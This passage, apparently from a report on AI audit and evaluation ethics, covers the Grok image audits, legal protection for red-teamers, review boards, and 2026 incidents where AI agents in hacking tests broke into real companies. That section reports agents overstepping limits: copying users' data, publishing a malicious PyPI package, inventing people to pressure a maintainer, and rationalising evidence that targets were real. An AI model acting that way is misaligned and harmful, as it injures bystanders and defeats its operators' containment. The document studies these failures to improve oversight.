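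*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports an audit by the non-profit AI Forensics. On 2 January, AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts from the previous eight days that mentioned Grok, and 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users. It then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether they wore "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. About 53 percent of the images showed someone in minimal attire, and most of these people appeared to be women.

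Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found similar proportions. A sample that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points for a figure near one half. It is almost useless for checking the 2 percent of images in which someone appeared to be 18 or younger, because it would contain only about two of them. The audit examined that group separately by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

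CCDH estimated the total for all of X. It classified a sample of 20,000 images with the help of AI and multiplied the share that was sexualised by the number of images Grok had produced:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × about 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports these figures. If the sample was random, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is much less precise because it rests on 101 images, which scale up to about 23,000, with a plausible range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

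Both ranges depend on the AI having classified every image correctly and on everyone agreeing what "sexualised" means, and people clearly don't agree on that. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. CCDH's 65 percent also included men and children and covered 11 days, while the newspaper's count covered nine. The 41, 53 and 65 percent figures therefore measure slightly different things. All three support the conclusion that Grok was producing such images on an enormous scale, but CCDH's total of 3,002,712 is misleadingly precise.

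None of the percentages measures how many people had agreed or objected to the images. However, AI Forensics found that 97.5 percent of the replies that mentioned Grok were to someone else's post.

### What happened to the pictures

The auditors deceived nobody in these audits, but they held sensitive material about thousands of people. The women and children in the pictures had the strongest claim to be asked for consent. The auditors could not have asked them all, and some of those asked would have learned from the request that the image existed.

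Using AI to classify the images spared staff from looking at most of them. But Gemini runs on Google's computers, so AI Forensics presumably sent the victims' pictures to Google. AI Forensics could have avoided this by running a model on its own machines. Bouchaud does not describe how AI Forensics stored the images, who could open them or when it would delete them. Those details matter especially for the pictures of children, which could also have exposed the auditors to criminal liability.

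AI Forensics withheld the images of minors and blurred the extremist pictures it published. However, it quoted several users' requests word for word, including a very explicit one, though a paraphrase would have made the same point. It also stated that the requests all concerned the same original post. Most of the material was still online, so anyone who typed one of those requests into X's search box might have found the young person it was about.

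AI Forensics also guessed the gender of the users who had requested images, first from their profile pictures and then from their first names. It classified 83.1 percent as male by face and 83.5 percent by name. These estimates help to show who was making the requests, but they are so close that analysing the faces was probably unnecessary. Data minimisation would have favoured using only the names, or not inferring gender at all, since the audit was mainly about Grok.

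CCDH identified well-known victims in its findings. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* repeats the names of several singers and actors and a description of an altered picture of a European deputy prime minister. Using famous people as examples attracts attention, but these people had not agreed to it.

Keeping some records let CCDH check on 15 January whether its 101 images of children were still online. It found that 29 were still publicly available in posts, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Other images could still be opened through their direct links after X had removed the posts. CCDH needed the links for this check, but not necessarily copies of the pictures.

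### Why no review board was involved

The Common Rule did not require CCDH, AI Forensics or The New York Times to consult an IRB, since there is no sign that a federal agency supported their audits. They could have hired a commercial board, as the organisers of the laboratory trial with novices did, but few newspapers would let an outside committee decide whether an investigation could go ahead.

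A review board at a federally funded university might not have done much better. On a strict reading of "about whom" in the federal definition of a human subject, a study of ChatGPT's replies to an invented teenager has no human subjects. The people in the Grok images were real and often recognisable, but the images were public, so the exemption for publicly available information would probably have applied, even when a user had requested an image to humiliate the person in it.

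Where the GDPR applies, it gives these people more protection. It makes exceptions for journalism and research, but auditors who rely on these exceptions should still be able to explain why they needed each kind of data.

### Sandvig v. Barr

Test accounts raise a separate legal problem because most companies forbid false information in their terms of service. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to create fake job seekers and vacancies on sites such as LinkedIn to test whether race, gender or age affected how the sites ranked candidates. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization", and prosecutors might have argued that breaking a site's terms counted as unauthorized access. Wilson, Mislove, Sandvig and others sued the government in 2016.

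In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., decided that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge reasoned that these terms are long and change often, so they give people poor notice of what could send them to prison, and that enforcing them through criminal law would turn "each webmaster into his own legislature".

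Urman and colleagues describe the decision as establishing that researchers can't be prosecuted for such audits, which is too strong. The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protects the audits, and noted that breaking a site's terms of service could still have consequences in civil law. The ACLU of D.C., which helped bring the case, calls the ruling "just one judge's opinion" in its summary, *Sandvig v. Barr*, and points out that no order stopped the government from prosecuting. The researchers dropped their appeal after the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but the Court left open whether a contract alone could put a computer off limits under the Act.

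The planned audit would label every fake profile and vacancy as fake, so that employers and job seekers would not waste time on them. That precaution would be harder to use now, because a hiring system built on a language model could read the label and treat the profile differently.

In court, the government argued that the researchers had no right to sue because they had no concrete plans. The judge cited an IRB's approval of Wilson's work, and the funding, as evidence of concrete plans.

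Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) warn in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* that researchers who use false identities can still run into other laws, such as those against wire fraud and identity fraud. They discovered the problem while planning to test age-verification systems with disguises and various identity cards. A false birthday on a free account seems a weak basis for a fraud case. But if chatbot companies start requiring official documents, an auditor testing whether a child could get past the check may have to present a false one.

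*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* argues that Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act allows researchers to break a platform's terms when they study systemic risks. The article requires very large platforms to give researchers access to publicly available data, so it supports collecting Grok's posts more clearly than creating fake users. Even so, Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into sexual images made without consent.

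### The proposal for a safe harbour

An auditor is much more likely to lose an account than to go to prison. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Researchers who depend on access to a model may avoid testing it for the most serious faults. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

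Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also try not to suspend these researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers in advance, or researchers could appeal after a suspension, ideally to an independent reviewer. Neither commitment would protect researchers from criminal charges.

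In return, the researchers would have to respect privacy, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete every copy of the data.

These duties come from computer security and suit flaws that criminals have not yet found. They fit the Grok case badly because anyone on X could already see how to make the images. Staying silent for 90 days would have protected the company and left the victims worse off. An auditor also can't count abusive images without collecting some of them. A safe harbour for this kind of audit would need an exception for harm that is already public and specific rules for handling victims' pictures.

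### Which developers have adopted it

OpenAI acted first, extending its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. The wording may not cover a campaign group or newspaper. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a later summary of the same work, states that none of the seven developers examined offered comprehensive protection.

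According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), both Anthropic and OpenAI gave safety researchers credit to use their models, typically up to $1,000, but the standard usage policies still applied. The credit therefore did not protect researchers if the tests it was meant to fund broke those policies.

HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with security testers, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms, and to support researchers if third parties pursue them. HackerOne lists Anthropic among its customers, but its announcement does not name any company that has adopted the safe harbour. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*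 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside testing. Anthropic's disclosure policy, for instance, asks researchers to coordinate with the company before they publish a vulnerability.

In March, OpenAI (2026) began paying outsiders who report certain safety problems, such as ways to hijack an AI agent. The programme excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), but it may reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to harm, case by case. CCDH obtained a suicide plan by claiming that the request was for a presentation. This would probably count as a jailbreak, although the plan is the kind of harm that the programme is supposed to prevent.

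Developers have adopted parts of the proposal, mostly for security flaws and for researchers they approve. An uninvited auditor who opens an account posing as a teenager still has little protection.

### Should auditors need ethical approval first?

The audits of ChatGPT and Grok both contain mistakes that an outside reader could have caught, which is a good argument for some kind of review. But requiring approval before an audit starts could easily stop useful audits. If the company gave the approval, it could refuse its critics. A university has weaker reasons to refuse, but Urman and colleagues point out that its lawyers and IRB gain nothing by taking a risk. In their experience, the lawyers typically forbid the data collection and the IRB says it is outside its competence. Researchers then often go ahead without formal approval, and may have to face a large company without their university's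 support. The incentives they describe are real, although the account is based on the experience of a few researchers rather than a survey.

A slow ethics review could do as much damage as a refusal. AI Forensics collected its data on 2 January and published its findings by 5 January. X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Governments were also investigating, so nobody can tell how much the audit contributed to these changes. But if a review committee had taken a month to reply, it would have approved the audit after both of them.

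The mistakes mostly concerned data handling and publication. Without any power to forbid the audits, a reviewer could have asked AI Forensics to paraphrase the users' requests and set a date for deleting the images, and asked CCDH to leave out the suicide note. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise recommends a safe harbour whose conditions can be checked later, if a dispute arises. Checking later protects auditors from a veto, but it comes too late for a victim whose picture an auditor has already exposed. Auditors who handle such material should therefore have someone independent read their report before they publish it, even if they collect the data without permission. The team that audited TikTok included legal and ethics experts from the start, and AI Forensics could have asked a similar expert to spend an afternoon reading its short report.

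## When a test harms people outside it: the 2026 agent break-ins

An auditor who opens a test account chooses which company to deceive and can work out beforehand who else might be affected. In 2026, tests by several AI developers harmed organisations that nobody had chosen. The developers were testing the hacking skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, and some agents broke into the systems of real companies outside the tests.

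### What happened in Anthropic's tests

Developers test whether a model can hack because they need to know what criminals could do with it. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice machine and find hidden information. Anthropic used exercises built by Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity evaluations, and told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

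Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents over seven test runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic had not told the model in any of them which systems it was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't solve its exercise and came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. It attacked that company in four separate runs. In the worst one, it downloaded the email addresses of all the users of the company's app, copied chat histories and deleted an account. The model counted 433 users, though other AI agents may have created a few of those accounts.
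- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it, less than an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that check new packages. One firm's system leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It then broke into another company's system and downloaded files, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real.
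- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so did not work. It took control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information.

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly said so for only 1 percent of it.

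Telling a model that it is in a simulation is therefore a poor safeguard. It may have made things worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

### Meta, Google and OpenAI

Meta confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had also broken into another company's systems. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account.

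Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, again during a test by Irregular. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had thought the three sites were part of its test and stopped each time it realised they belonged to real companies (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). It reportedly took no information from them (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026).

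OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts this with the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic. A careful check of the network settings could have prevented the incidents involving Irregular, but might not have stopped OpenAI's models.

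### How the owners found out

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three incidents on 24 July, the earliest from April, and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic reached two of the organisations before publishing its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

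The search missed the January incident with Opus 4.6, which came to light only in August. The model had changed the machine's settings to make it easier to enter. If nobody reversed the change, the machine may have stayed exposed for about seven months.

Google says it made sure the three companies knew, but has not said when. Irregular says it notified the developers in late July, more than two months after the break-ins. The public learned of the break-ins in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them.

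By September Anthropic had notified "all affected parties", but it does not say whether these included the people whose email addresses and chats Opus 4.7 had copied. The company that ran the app would normally be responsible for telling them. Under the GDPR, for example, a company must generally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, and must also tell the people concerned if the risk to them is high. A company that has not noticed a break-in can't do either until the developer tells it.

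### Why the Common Rule hardly applies

The Common Rule probably did not cover these private companies' tests, but it would have made little difference if a federally funded university had run them. The plan would have described a model, some practice machines and a fictional company, so a board would have found no human subjects and ended its review. The organisations the agents entered are not living individuals, and nobody had set out to study them or the people who worked there.

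The app's users have a better claim to be human subjects. Their chat histories were identifiable private information, and the testers obtained it, though by accident and through the model. A strict reader of "about whom" would object that the research was about the model. Even if a board decided that the users were human subjects, it would do so after the model had copied their data.

The Common Rule's reporting requirement, which extends to risks to people outside a study, would not have helped much either. It doesn't apply to a project that a board has classed as outside the rule, so the board might never hear of the break-in.

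### The European inquiries

The EU's AI Act covers private developers. According to Foo (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the European Commission on their incidents by 31 July. In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes the requests as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

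Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and developers run most tests of dangerous skills before release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex (2026) that the exemption can't create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

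The Act's text gives Uuk some support, because the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition seems to be written for planned trials, and a supposedly sealed test that reaches the internet by mistake does not fit it well. Uuk's reading still fits the exemption's purpose better, because lawmakers wanted to leave researchers free to experiment, and researchers can do that without being allowed to enter a stranger's database.

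### Emails about privacy law

University boards had already faced studies that burdened people outside the usual definition of a research subject. In 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands sent website operators automated emails from invented senders to learn how websites put privacy law into practice. They asked how the sites handled requests for personal data under the GDPR or California's privacy law, and cited the law and its deadline for a reply.

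Some recipients thought the emails were the first step towards a lawsuit. Some of them ran small sites as a hobby, and some said they had spent time or money on legal advice. Princeton's IRB had decided beforehand that the study was not human-subjects research. This was correct on a strict reading, because the emails asked about a website's procedures and not about the person who answered. But the emails could still make the person who opened them worry about being sued.

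Jonathan Mayer, the Princeton professor who led the study, apologised in December 2021. The team stopped sending the emails, told recipients they could ignore them, and promised to delete the replies.

### The flawed Linux patches

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used invented names to submit a handful of deliberately flawed changes to Linux, the operating-system core that runs Android phones and most web servers. They wanted to see whether the maintainers, the programmers who review such changes, would notice the flaws. Wu and Lu said they always stepped in before a flaw could enter the code. A later review by the Linux Foundation's technical advisory board found that the maintainers had rejected or ignored all the flawed changes.

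Wu and Lu did not consult their IRB beforehand because they thought they were studying a process, not people. When they asked afterwards, the board agreed that this was not human research. The maintainers disagreed, because the researchers had lied to them and wasted their time, and a mistake could have put a security flaw into an enormous number of devices.

In April 2021, after the same research group submitted more suspicious changes, a senior maintainer banned the university from contributing. Linux developers then rechecked several hundred of its earlier contributions and found most of them sound. The university's computer science department suspended the research. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

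In both studies, the board decided only whether the regulation applied, not whether the study was ethical. Researchers can easily mistake that decision for approval.

The researchers could have avoided much of the harm because they knew whom they would approach. Wu and Lu could have asked the project's leaders for permission without warning individual reviewers, much as a company's managers may approve a surprise test of their own staff. Princeton's team could have left out the legal deadline. Anthropic and Google could not have asked their victims for consent because they didn't know who the victims would be.

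### An AI agent tries the same thing

The closest parallel to the Linux study is a July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which compared seven models on simulated networks with internet access deliberately switched on. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

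AISI found no evidence of lasting damage, but it acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance. AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. It then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users the agent had dealt with.

Unlike the Minnesota researchers, AISI did not intend to deceive anyone. But it had chosen to give the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it admits it did not reconsider this choice quickly enough as models improved. Limiting the agents to a list of approved download sites would have given them much of what they needed at far less risk to strangers.

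### The Menlo Report

Computer scientists saw this gap in research ethics long before AI agents existed. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapted the Belmont principles to research on computers and networks. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work, and *Ethics governance development* (Finn and Shilton, 2023) describes the report's makers as a group of computer scientists, government funders and lawyers.

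The Menlo Report keeps Belmont's three principles and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Under this principle, researchers must find out which laws and contracts apply to their work, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do.

The larger change is that Dittrich and colleagues would ask whether an activity has "human-harming potential", even if it has no human subjects. Researchers should first identify everyone with a stake in the work, including a system's users, the companies that run it and criminals who might exploit the findings. Respect for persons then extends to people "who are not targets of research yet are impacted", which would have included the website operators and the Linux maintainers.

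One example from Dittrich and colleagues closely resembles the 2026 incidents. A researcher who studies live malicious software has to run it, and it may escape and infect other people's computers despite several layers of protection. Dittrich and colleagues do not forbid such work, but they want reviewers to weigh the danger against what the research may teach and against the crashes and infections that users face anyway.

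That last comparison is more useful for judging how likely and how serious an accident would be than for deciding whether it would be acceptable. Criminals attack companies every day, so a developer could use the comparison to excuse too much, arguing that one more break-in adds little to the risk companies already face. But a company that criminals regularly attack has still not agreed to be attacked by researchers.

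### What its principles would have required in 2026

A list of stakeholders for a hacking test would have included any real company with the same name as the fictional target, the owners of neighbouring machines on the network, and public services such as PyPI. A simple search would have shown Irregular that the name it chose belonged to an active website. A different name might have spared the company whose users' data Opus 4.7 copied.

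Beneficence would have required the testers to check the network themselves before starting. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet and watching the tests as they ran could have exposed the problem sooner. These precautions would not have made the tests less realistic, because Anthropic had meant the tests to be sealed. The open connection put strangers at risk without any offsetting scientific benefit.

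Reviewers could also have asked what the model should do if it reached something unexpected. Anthropic's later experiments suggest clear limits help. When researchers replayed part of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real site about 69 percent of the time. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut this rate to about 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading. An explicit note from the operator cut the rate to zero. When its instructions allowed it to stop without penalty, the unreleased research model always abandoned its task soon after losing its target.

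However, a test of a strong model also needs barriers that work even if the model ignores its instructions. A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. These replays began in the middle of an attack, so they may understate how well an instruction works from the start.

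Dittrich and colleagues advise researchers to prepare a list of people to notify if an accident happens. When it is impractical to tell everyone affected, they suggest telling a service provider that can limit the harm, as AISI did with GitHub. Nobody could have listed the 2026 victims in advance, but a developer could have decided who would trace the owner of an unknown system, how soon, and what to do if the owner did not reply.

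The principle of justice is harder to apply because nobody chose the victims. Anthropic writes that basic methods were enough to get in, so the agents in effect selected organisations with poor security. These organisations bore the burden, and they may also have been the least able to notice an attack or repair the damage.

The Menlo Report also calls for researchers to destroy risky data after a reasonable period. But a proper investigation needs the full record of what the agent did. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its transcripts. Anthropic could first remove the users' names and chats from most of them, because a reviewer can judge the model's conduct without knowing whose messages it copied. Anthropic does not say whether it has done so.

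### What the principles leave unenforced

Dittrich and colleagues address corporate researchers as well as universities, but they recommend no means of enforcement and rely on researchers to regulate themselves. The 2026 tests did not need approval under the Menlo principles, and nobody can penalise a developer for ignoring them. The Menlo Report was eight years old when researchers sent the flawed patches to the Linux maintainers, yet the Minnesota board still asked only whether the work was human research.

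Even a board that adopted the principles might not be able to apply them. Dittrich and colleagues warn that boards often lack technical expertise, and a typical member could not tell from a protocol whether a practice network was really sealed. Anthropic and Irregular had that expertise, but both missed the open connection. The principles also don't specify which company has to check that the network is sealed when one builds the test and the other supplies the model.

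Computer-crime law does not reliably fill the gap. In the United States, the main offences require intentional access to a computer without permission, and a developer who believed its agent was in a sealed network could deny that intent. A victim might sue for negligence, but would have to learn of the break-in and show the losses it caused.

Anthropic has since set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without safeguards, but those are one company's rules. In an August letter about Meta's incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations. Of these, a duty to disclose would probably help victims most, if it set a deadline for telling the owner of the affected system as well as the government.

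## Review bodies and methods proposed for AI evaluation

The Menlo Report asked researchers to consider strangers their work might affect, but gave nobody the power to enforce this. Universities, companies and individual researchers have since tried to address the problem. Some have set up new committees, which need a way to make researchers comply that doesn't depend on the Common Rule. Others have proposed ways to weigh the harm of a test, or changes to how existing boards work. Most of these efforts were aimed at AI research in general, so not all of them would cover red-team exercises or outside audits.

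### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Most AI research at Stanford University goes ahead without IRB review, but researchers nearly always need grants. In 2020, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) began to withhold certain grants until applicants had completed the Ethics and Society Review (ESR).

In the process that Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues describe in *ESR* (2021), applicants add a statement of a page or more to their grant proposal, describing the risks of the work to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and what they will do about them. The institute first picks the proposals it would like to fund. At least two professors then read each one, one from a related field and one from a different field, and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals. It approves some immediately and asks other applicants to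 respond to its comments, sometimes more than once. It can recommend against a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

In its first year, the panel reviewed six proposals for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all six teams seeking large grants and ten of those seeking small ones to respond, and eventually supported every proposal. One team wanted to build technology that detects stress at work. The researchers had warned in their statement that employers or repressive governments could use it for surveillance, and the panel asked which design features would reduce that risk. The researchers promised to explain the technology's privacy protections in every paper from the project. That is a weak safeguard, because an employer who copied the technology could leave the protections out.

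Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. Of these, 58 percent said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. But the respondents were judging their own projects, a few had applied because of the review, and Bernstein and colleagues had set up the programme themselves. In follow-up interviews with 16 grant holders, only four could name a concrete change, though six more expected the review to shape their work later.

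By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation. The most common risks were bias, in 80 percent of projects, and deliberate misuse, in 61 percent. One team planned a program to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and realised that it could help someone design a poison. The team offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor who used it, but the panel wanted more. After consulting officials, companies and other scientists, the team concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the ESR, which began developing its own framework for such cases. The letter does not report how many projects the panel has opposed, or whether its advice has prevented any harm.

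A red team that publishes a working attack risks long-range harm, which IRBs should not consider under the Common Rule. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) would therefore be useful for a grant-funded study of attacks on chatbots.

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) offers less protection to red-teamers. Bernstein and colleagues found that many applicants wrote about risks to participants, and changed the instructions to make clear that the IRB handles those risks. But an IRB that strictly reads "about whom" in the federal definition of a human subject may decide that a red-teamer is not one. The ESR and the IRB could then each assume that the other was protecting red-teamers. The ESR also has no leverage over a company that funds its own tests.

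### Committees inside companies

A company controls its own staff and budget, so its ethics committee could review tests that no university panel can. Microsoft Research set up an Ethics Review Program in 2013 and Google DeepMind an Institutional Review Committee in 2019, according to McKee, who works at Google DeepMind. Bernstein and colleagues drew on the Microsoft programme because it considers effects on communities as well as individuals.

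Outsiders know little about what company ethics committees decide. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British study, drew on workshops with 42 people from research institutions and interviews with eight experts. The study found that company committees tended to consider a wider range of harms than university boards and to have more staff. One company's committee reviewed projects at several stages, including after publication. Another company gave its researchers a list of public datasets to avoid because of doubts about consent.

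None of the company committees in the study had a lay member or an outside expert. Some committees could stop a project, while others could only advise. Many companies kept their committees' procedures and decisions secret to protect their commercial interests, and outside experts often had to sign confidentiality agreements before they could help.

Secrecy is a particular problem for evaluation because the results can cost the company money. Employees may have to review a test that could delay a product, or a study of whether customers are becoming dependent on it. McKee recommends reviewers who would not profit from the results. Employees who own company shares would fail that standard whenever the test concerned an important product.

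Other review boards face financial pressure too, since universities want grants and companies pay commercial IRBs to review their studies. But every IRB must have at least one outside member, and a company could easily add one to its own review committee. It could also publish short summaries of the committee's decisions with the trade secrets removed.

A committee may also have no real power. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI in companies, government, universities and non-profits. Eight of them described a board that reviewed algorithms, mostly in health care and finance. Three of these boards, including the only one in the technology sector, had no power to decide anything. Some boards measured their success by counting reviews or approvals.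 One used the absence of public failures, which an organisation could also achieve by hiding its failures. These boards mainly review the systems an organisation builds or uses, not how it tests them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have protected different groups. OpenAI sent its trial of emotional reliance on ChatGPT to a commercial IRB, but applied its own data policy when it analysed customers' chats. In 2022, Anthropic took advice on protecting its red-teamers. After the 2026 break-ins, it set requirements for outside testers who run its unreleased models without safeguards, which should mainly help bystanders. A developer would do better to consider testers, data subjects and bystanders in one review before the test, because protecting one group can endanger another. For example, replacing human red-teamers with AI agents spares the testers, but an agent may get into a stranger's computer.

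### A formula for choosing between tests

A committee that considers several groups at once needs some way to compare their interests. Gupta and colleagues, whose framework came up earlier in connection with face audits, express the comparison as a formula. The score of a possible evaluation *a* is:

U(a) = E[IG(a)] − Σⱼ wⱼ E[EHⱼ(a)] − E[cost(a)]

IG is the information gained. EHⱼ is one type of ethical harm, such as loss of privacy, and wⱼ is the weight the team gives it. Σⱼ is the sum of the weighted harms across all types. The score uses expected values, written E, because nobody knows in advance what a test will find or whom it will hurt. An expected value is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. The team should choose the evaluation with the highest score.

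Suppose a developer wants to know how its chatbot treats users who are thinking about suicide. In one design, paid red-teamers invent such users and act them out. In the other, a program sends the chatbot messages from customers' real conversations. The developer gives the two designs these invented scores:

| | Paid red-teamers | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Information gained | 100 | 80 |
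| Distress to testers | 20 | 2 |
| Loss of privacy | 5 | 25 |
| Cost | 30 | 10 |

If both types of harm have a weight of 1, the red-teamers score 100 − 20 − 5 − 30 = 45 and the real conversations score 80 − 2 − 25 − 10 = 43. If the developer doubles the weight on distress, the red-teamers score 25 and the real conversations 41. If it doubles the weight on privacy instead, the red-teamers score 40 and the real conversations 18. Which option scores higher therefore depends on the weights, even though the tests are the same.

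A company could therefore pick the design it prefers and then find weights to justify it. One precaution is to agree on the weights before estimating the harms, ideally with someone outside the company. Another is to calculate the weights at which the result changes. In this example, using red-teamers comes out better whenever the weight on privacy is more than 0.9 times the weight on distress. A reviewer who knows that figure can argue about whether privacy deserves that much weight, which is hard to do from the two totals alone.

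Averaging can also make a rare disaster look minor. If a test has a one-in-1,000 chance of a break-in that would do 10,000 points of harm, the formula adds only 10 points of expected harm, half the harm to the red-teamers in the example. Gupta and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulators look at the whole range of possible accidents and add safety margins for what they can't predict. Tests of hacking agents need similar treatment, with barriers strict enough for the worst plausible outcome.

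The value of the information is just as uncertain as the harm. Gupta and colleagues refine the formula by measuring this value as how much better off everyone is after the best response to the results than if nobody had acted on them. If a developer would release the same chatbot whatever the test found, the test has no value by this measure and can't justify distressing anyone. Gupta and colleagues also warn that developers can easily discount the immediate harm to red-teamers because they hope for a safer system later.

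### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no separate term for consent. If the customers in the example had agreed to lend their conversations, the loss of privacy might be smaller, but the formula would count the remaining loss the same way as harm to people nobody had asked. A team could count the lack of consent as another harm with its own weight, but then enough information would outweigh any refusal. Under the Belmont principle of respect for persons, people can refuse without having to show that their refusal is worth more than the study.

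Asking testers for consent also makes the estimate of harm more accurate. A committee can only guess how a typical tester will feel after an hour of talking about suicide, but a prospective tester whose brother killed himself knows much more about how she would feel, and she can turn the job down without giving a reason.

But consent alone is not enough. People who need money may agree to work that harms them, and red-teamers can't consent on behalf of a stranger whose data the chatbot might reveal. A committee could first reject any design that used people without their consent, unless it met something like the Common Rule's conditions for a waiver, and then use the formula to compare the rest. Gupta and colleagues mention a similar alternative, in which a team considers only tests whose expected harm is below a fixed limit.

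IRBs already work roughly this way, since they weigh risks against benefits but can waive consent only within fixed limits. Gupta and colleagues think outside review boards would be most useful for evaluations that affect people who have not consented. They want these boards to help plan the tests, because auditors and companies now tend to record such concerns only after testing.

### McKee's guidelines

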